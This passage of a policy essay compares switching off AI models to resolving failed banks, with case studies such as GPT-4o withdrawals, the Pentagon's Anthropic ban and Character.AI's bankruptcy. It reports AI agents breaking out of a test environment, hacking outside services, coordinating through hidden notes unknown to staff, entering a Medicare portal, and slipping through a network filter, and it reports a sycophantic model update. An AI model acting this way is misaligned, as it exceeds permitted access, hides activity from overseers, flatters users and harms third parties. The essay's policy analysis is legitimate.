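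By Thursday the developer has a corrected model. Under Anthropic's proposal, a ban on new releases would end once the developer had corrected the violations, but there is no agreed test for returning a withdrawn model to service. The corrected version may also behave differently, so the hospital has to check it on its own scans before relying on it. Meanwhile, somebody has to review the scans and transfers that the faulty model handled before the shutdown.

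The lack of a substitute for a model that is shut down is the closest parallel to the missing liquidity backstop in the Swiss plan. AI developers and regulators have worked out more about how to stop a model than about how its users would manage without it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* acknowledges that preparations for losing control of an AI system are less developed than those for biological and cyber attacks, and lists infrastructure for shutting such systems down as a direction for future work.

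### Living wills for AI companies

Some writers have compared AI companies to banks. In October 2024, the West Hawaii Today opinion article *We may face another ‘too big to fail’ scenario* (2024) called OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and a few others too big to fail because large companies and the national security industry had come to depend on them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has proposed regulating large AI developers as companies, as well as regulating individual models. The United States already takes this approach in finance and insurance. Carnegie argues that both industries sell risky products that change too quickly for product rules to keep up.

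A natural next step would be a "living will", the American name for a bank's own plan for failing in an orderly way. An AI company's living will could specify who would run and pay for the servers if the company went bankrupt, and how customers would move elsewhere. A bail-in would probably not be enough, because the company would still need money every day for electricity and computing.

But living wills have a poor record in a crisis. Zhang (2026) notes in the *Iowa Law Review* that American banks, lawyers and regulators spent fifteen years on living wills and on a special procedure for liquidating large institutions, yet "nobody seemed to bother" with either when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023.

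Another objection is that AI companies are easier to replace than banks. In November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a government backstop could help finance its data centres, President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bail-out. He said the country had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want government guarantees. Sacks may be right if a company fails gradually and customers have months to move, but his argument is less reassuring if a popular model disappears overnight and its rivals have little spare capacity.

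A living will would also solve a different problem from a shutdown plan. It would aim to keep an insolvent AI company's models running under new owners, much as a resolution keeps a bank's services going, whereas authorities dealing with a dangerous model need it to stop, whoever owns it. A company could therefore have a good plan for its own bankruptcy and still leave a hospital with no way to decide which scans to read first when the model has to be switched off.

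## 2023 to 2026: what happened when switching off an AI system was costly

Companies and governments have already withdrawn AI systems, paused their training and ended contracts for them. Most of these cases were much smaller than the example of the hospital and the payment company, but real people had to make each decision, and some were worse off as a result.

### One model, withdrawn three times

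On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that all free users had it back by the next day and that paying users were due to follow within hours.

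The rollback caused little controversy. OpenAI had a version it knew worked, and users had been complaining about the update.

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. These customers did not accept GPT-5 as a substitute. OpenAI (2026) explained that the customers had wanted more time to move their creative work and other tasks to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

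On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, which is still 100,000 people per 100 million users. Some of them were furious, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sparks fresh fury by retiring GPT-4o model again*, and others built their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI went ahead this time, but it kept the model available to software developers, so GPT-4o went on running outside ChatGPT.

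Waiting six months made the withdrawal much easier, because almost everyone had moved to another model by then. OpenAI could wait because it was retiring an old product, not responding to a danger. If the model were dangerous, the same protests would be harder to interpret, because the people who rely most on a chatbot's warmth are likely to protest most when the chatbot is withdrawn, and they may also be the people it harms most.

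### Six months for the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department refused, and Anthropic did not drop its request. Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, also designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026).

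Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon six months because it had already built the technology into military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. According to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Trump says he is directing federal agencies to cease use of Anthropic*, the six months also applied to other agencies that used the company's products.

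The six-month timetable makes more sense as an estimate of how long the Pentagon needed to replace Claude than as a response to a supply-chain threat. Continuing to use Claude during that time was probably safe, because the dispute was about the terms of use, not a fault in the model.

The six months ran out in late August. Semafor reported that on 3 September the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for cyber operations. That does not show whether every military platform had stopped using Claude by then.

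In June the US government had reportedly given Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models. The legal grounds were different, so the comparison is rough. But the Pentagon would have faced the consequences of removing Claude from its own platforms overnight, whereas the June order mostly disrupted Anthropic and its customers.

### Selling a chatbot that people still use

Character.AI, which runs a service where people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had already settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide (Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). The company warned that the platform would shut down completely if nobody bought it (Tech Times UK, *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI*,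 2026).

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly created company, made the first bid for the platform, at USD 10 million, and won the December auction with a bid of more than USD 32 million. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and adult users will keep their accounts and chat histories. Disney will pay USD 20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and some of its legal claims. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete them around 31 December, 80 days after it filed for bankruptcy.

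There was time for an auction because people who stop using a chatbot do not take the company's cash with them, as Credit Suisse's depositors did. Smirks and Pangs tripled its offer while competing with other bidders, whereas UBS had done so as the state raised its guarantee. The court has a backup buyer, Immersive Holdings, in case the sale of the platform collapses.

The attorneys general of 42 states opposed the sale, objecting to the transfer of private conversations, many of them with children. They said that 2.1 million of the platform's more than 21 million American accounts belonged to minors. The buyer will not receive accounts of users under 18, which may protect some of the users most at risk. But the main purpose of the proceedings is to repay creditors, who can expect more for a working service than for a closed one. The proceedings were not designed to establish whether the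 chatbot was safe enough to keep running.

### OpenAI stops its own training

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about.

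OpenAI responded by pausing research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

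Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. Experts estimated that the computing power for investigating the hack alone cost between USD 4 million and USD 15 million. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, but work on customer products continued throughout.

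On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical threshold but said its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI launched Astra for a limited group of organisations two days later (Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026)), 27 days after the first warning.

Part of OpenAI's evidence came from tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. With the usual safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the tests and, under its own framework, also decided whether the result was good enough.

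The new controls soon proved incomplete. In September an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's safety case had assumed the model could not get online. The company stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

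Training resumed on 1 October. IANS dates the incident to 20 September, which would make the pause 11 days at most, but a Reuters report published by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates it to 2 September. Three weeks after training resumed, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

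### A breach that nobody reported for 84 days

Pausing an AI system depends on somebody noticing that something has gone wrong. On 18 June, before the Hugging Face hack, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the agency responsible 84 days later, on 10 September (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

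The agent opened both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Officials' emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra too, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

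OpenAI may have missed the breach in June, since it later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI's new procedure for training and testing makes a pause the default response to a serious alert. The monitoring system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. Staff therefore have to justify carrying on, whereas FINMA had to justify stepping in at Credit Suisse.

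A developer can adopt such a rule for training fairly easily, because a false alarm wastes some time and computing power. The rule would be much harder to apply to a model that hospitals use. OpenAI has a narrower version for Astra's customers that can stop a single suspicious task while the model stays available.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, specified the safeguards the company needed at each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

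*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which Anthropic put into effect on 24 February, dropped the promise. According to Axios, Anthropic argues in the new policy that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if others continued without strong safeguards. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

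Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to seriously interfere with its business.

Anthropic's argument has some force. When Switzerland resolves a bank, the bank's investors bear the losses whatever other countries do. By contrast, a developer that pauses alone stops only its own models, and a less careful rival may overtake it. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. Competition was always going to put a company that paused at a disadvantage, and a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it despite that disadvantage.

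The change also showed how easily a company can rewrite its own plan. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of the policy by 8 July. Credit Suisse could lobby for softer rules but could not issue its own.

Anthropic kept other commitments even when it lost business by doing so. Three days after the new policy took effect, Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not drop its two conditions on military use. Anthropic may have treated these conditions differently from a pause because it could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons without its rivals' help, but could not slow the whole industry by pausing alone.

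Anthropic chose to delay training its next model even after it had dropped the promise, so the most pessimistic predictions about the company were also partly wrong. That is to its credit, but outsiders can rely less on such a delay than on one a company has committed to in advance.

### Substitutes and costs

These cases are few, and many are known only because a company announced them. A developer that considers withdrawing a model and decides against it has little reason to tell anyone, so the public record probably makes shutdowns look easier than they are. Governments have also suspended chatbots, as Italy did with ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. Most of the cases are much smaller than the failure of a G-SIB. The winning bid for Character.AI's platform was about a hundredth of what UBS paid for Credit Suisse, and people who valued GPT-4o's conversational style did not depend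 on it for their wages.

| Case | Was a substitute ready? | Did the decision-maker bear the cost? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes, an earlier version | Very little | Rollback began after three days |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Yes, but many paying users rejected it | Yes, through unhappy customers | Back within 24 hours |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Yes, for almost everyone | Very little | Retired from ChatGPT after 15 days' notice |
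| Claude at the Pentagon, February 2026 | Not immediately | Yes, the military had to replace it | Six-month phase-out |
| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Other models, but almost no time to switch | Mostly not | Withdrawn, reportedly on 90 minutes' notice |
| OpenAI's training, July to October 2026 | Not needed, as customer products continued | Yes | Two pauses, the first lasting two weeks for most of the training affected |
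| Anthropic's promise to pause | No, rivals would have continued | It would have | Promise dropped |
| Character.AI, October 2026 | None arranged | Mostly the creditors | Sold to keep running, if the court approves |

Shutdowns were uncontroversial when users had a substitute they were happy to use. The withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025 shows the risk of letting the developer alone judge what counts as a substitute. GPT-5 was newer, but the customers who wanted GPT-4o back cared about other qualities.

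When there was no good substitute, it mattered more who would bear the consequences. The Pentagon gave itself time, and Anthropic dropped a promise that could have made it lose its position in the industry. The government moved fastest in June, when others bore most of the disruption. Moving fast is useful if a model is dangerous, but because the disruption fell mostly on others, officials had less reason to check whether the danger justified it.

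The seriousness of the danger could also explain some of this pattern. Nobody claimed that Claude would harm the Pentagon if it stayed in use for another six months, whereas OpenAI's agents had already broken into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that a company will follow its own plan when doing so sets it back. The setback was bearable, though, amounting to a few weeks' delay and some expensive engineering, and carrying on as before would have been hard to defend after a public hack of another company. OpenAI also did not have to take anything away from its customers. When an agent got online again in September, the company paused training and internal use of its most capable models but apparently left customers' access alone. That may have been the right decision, since the gap was in its research network, but it means neither pause tested whether OpenAI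 would withdraw a model its customers were paying for.
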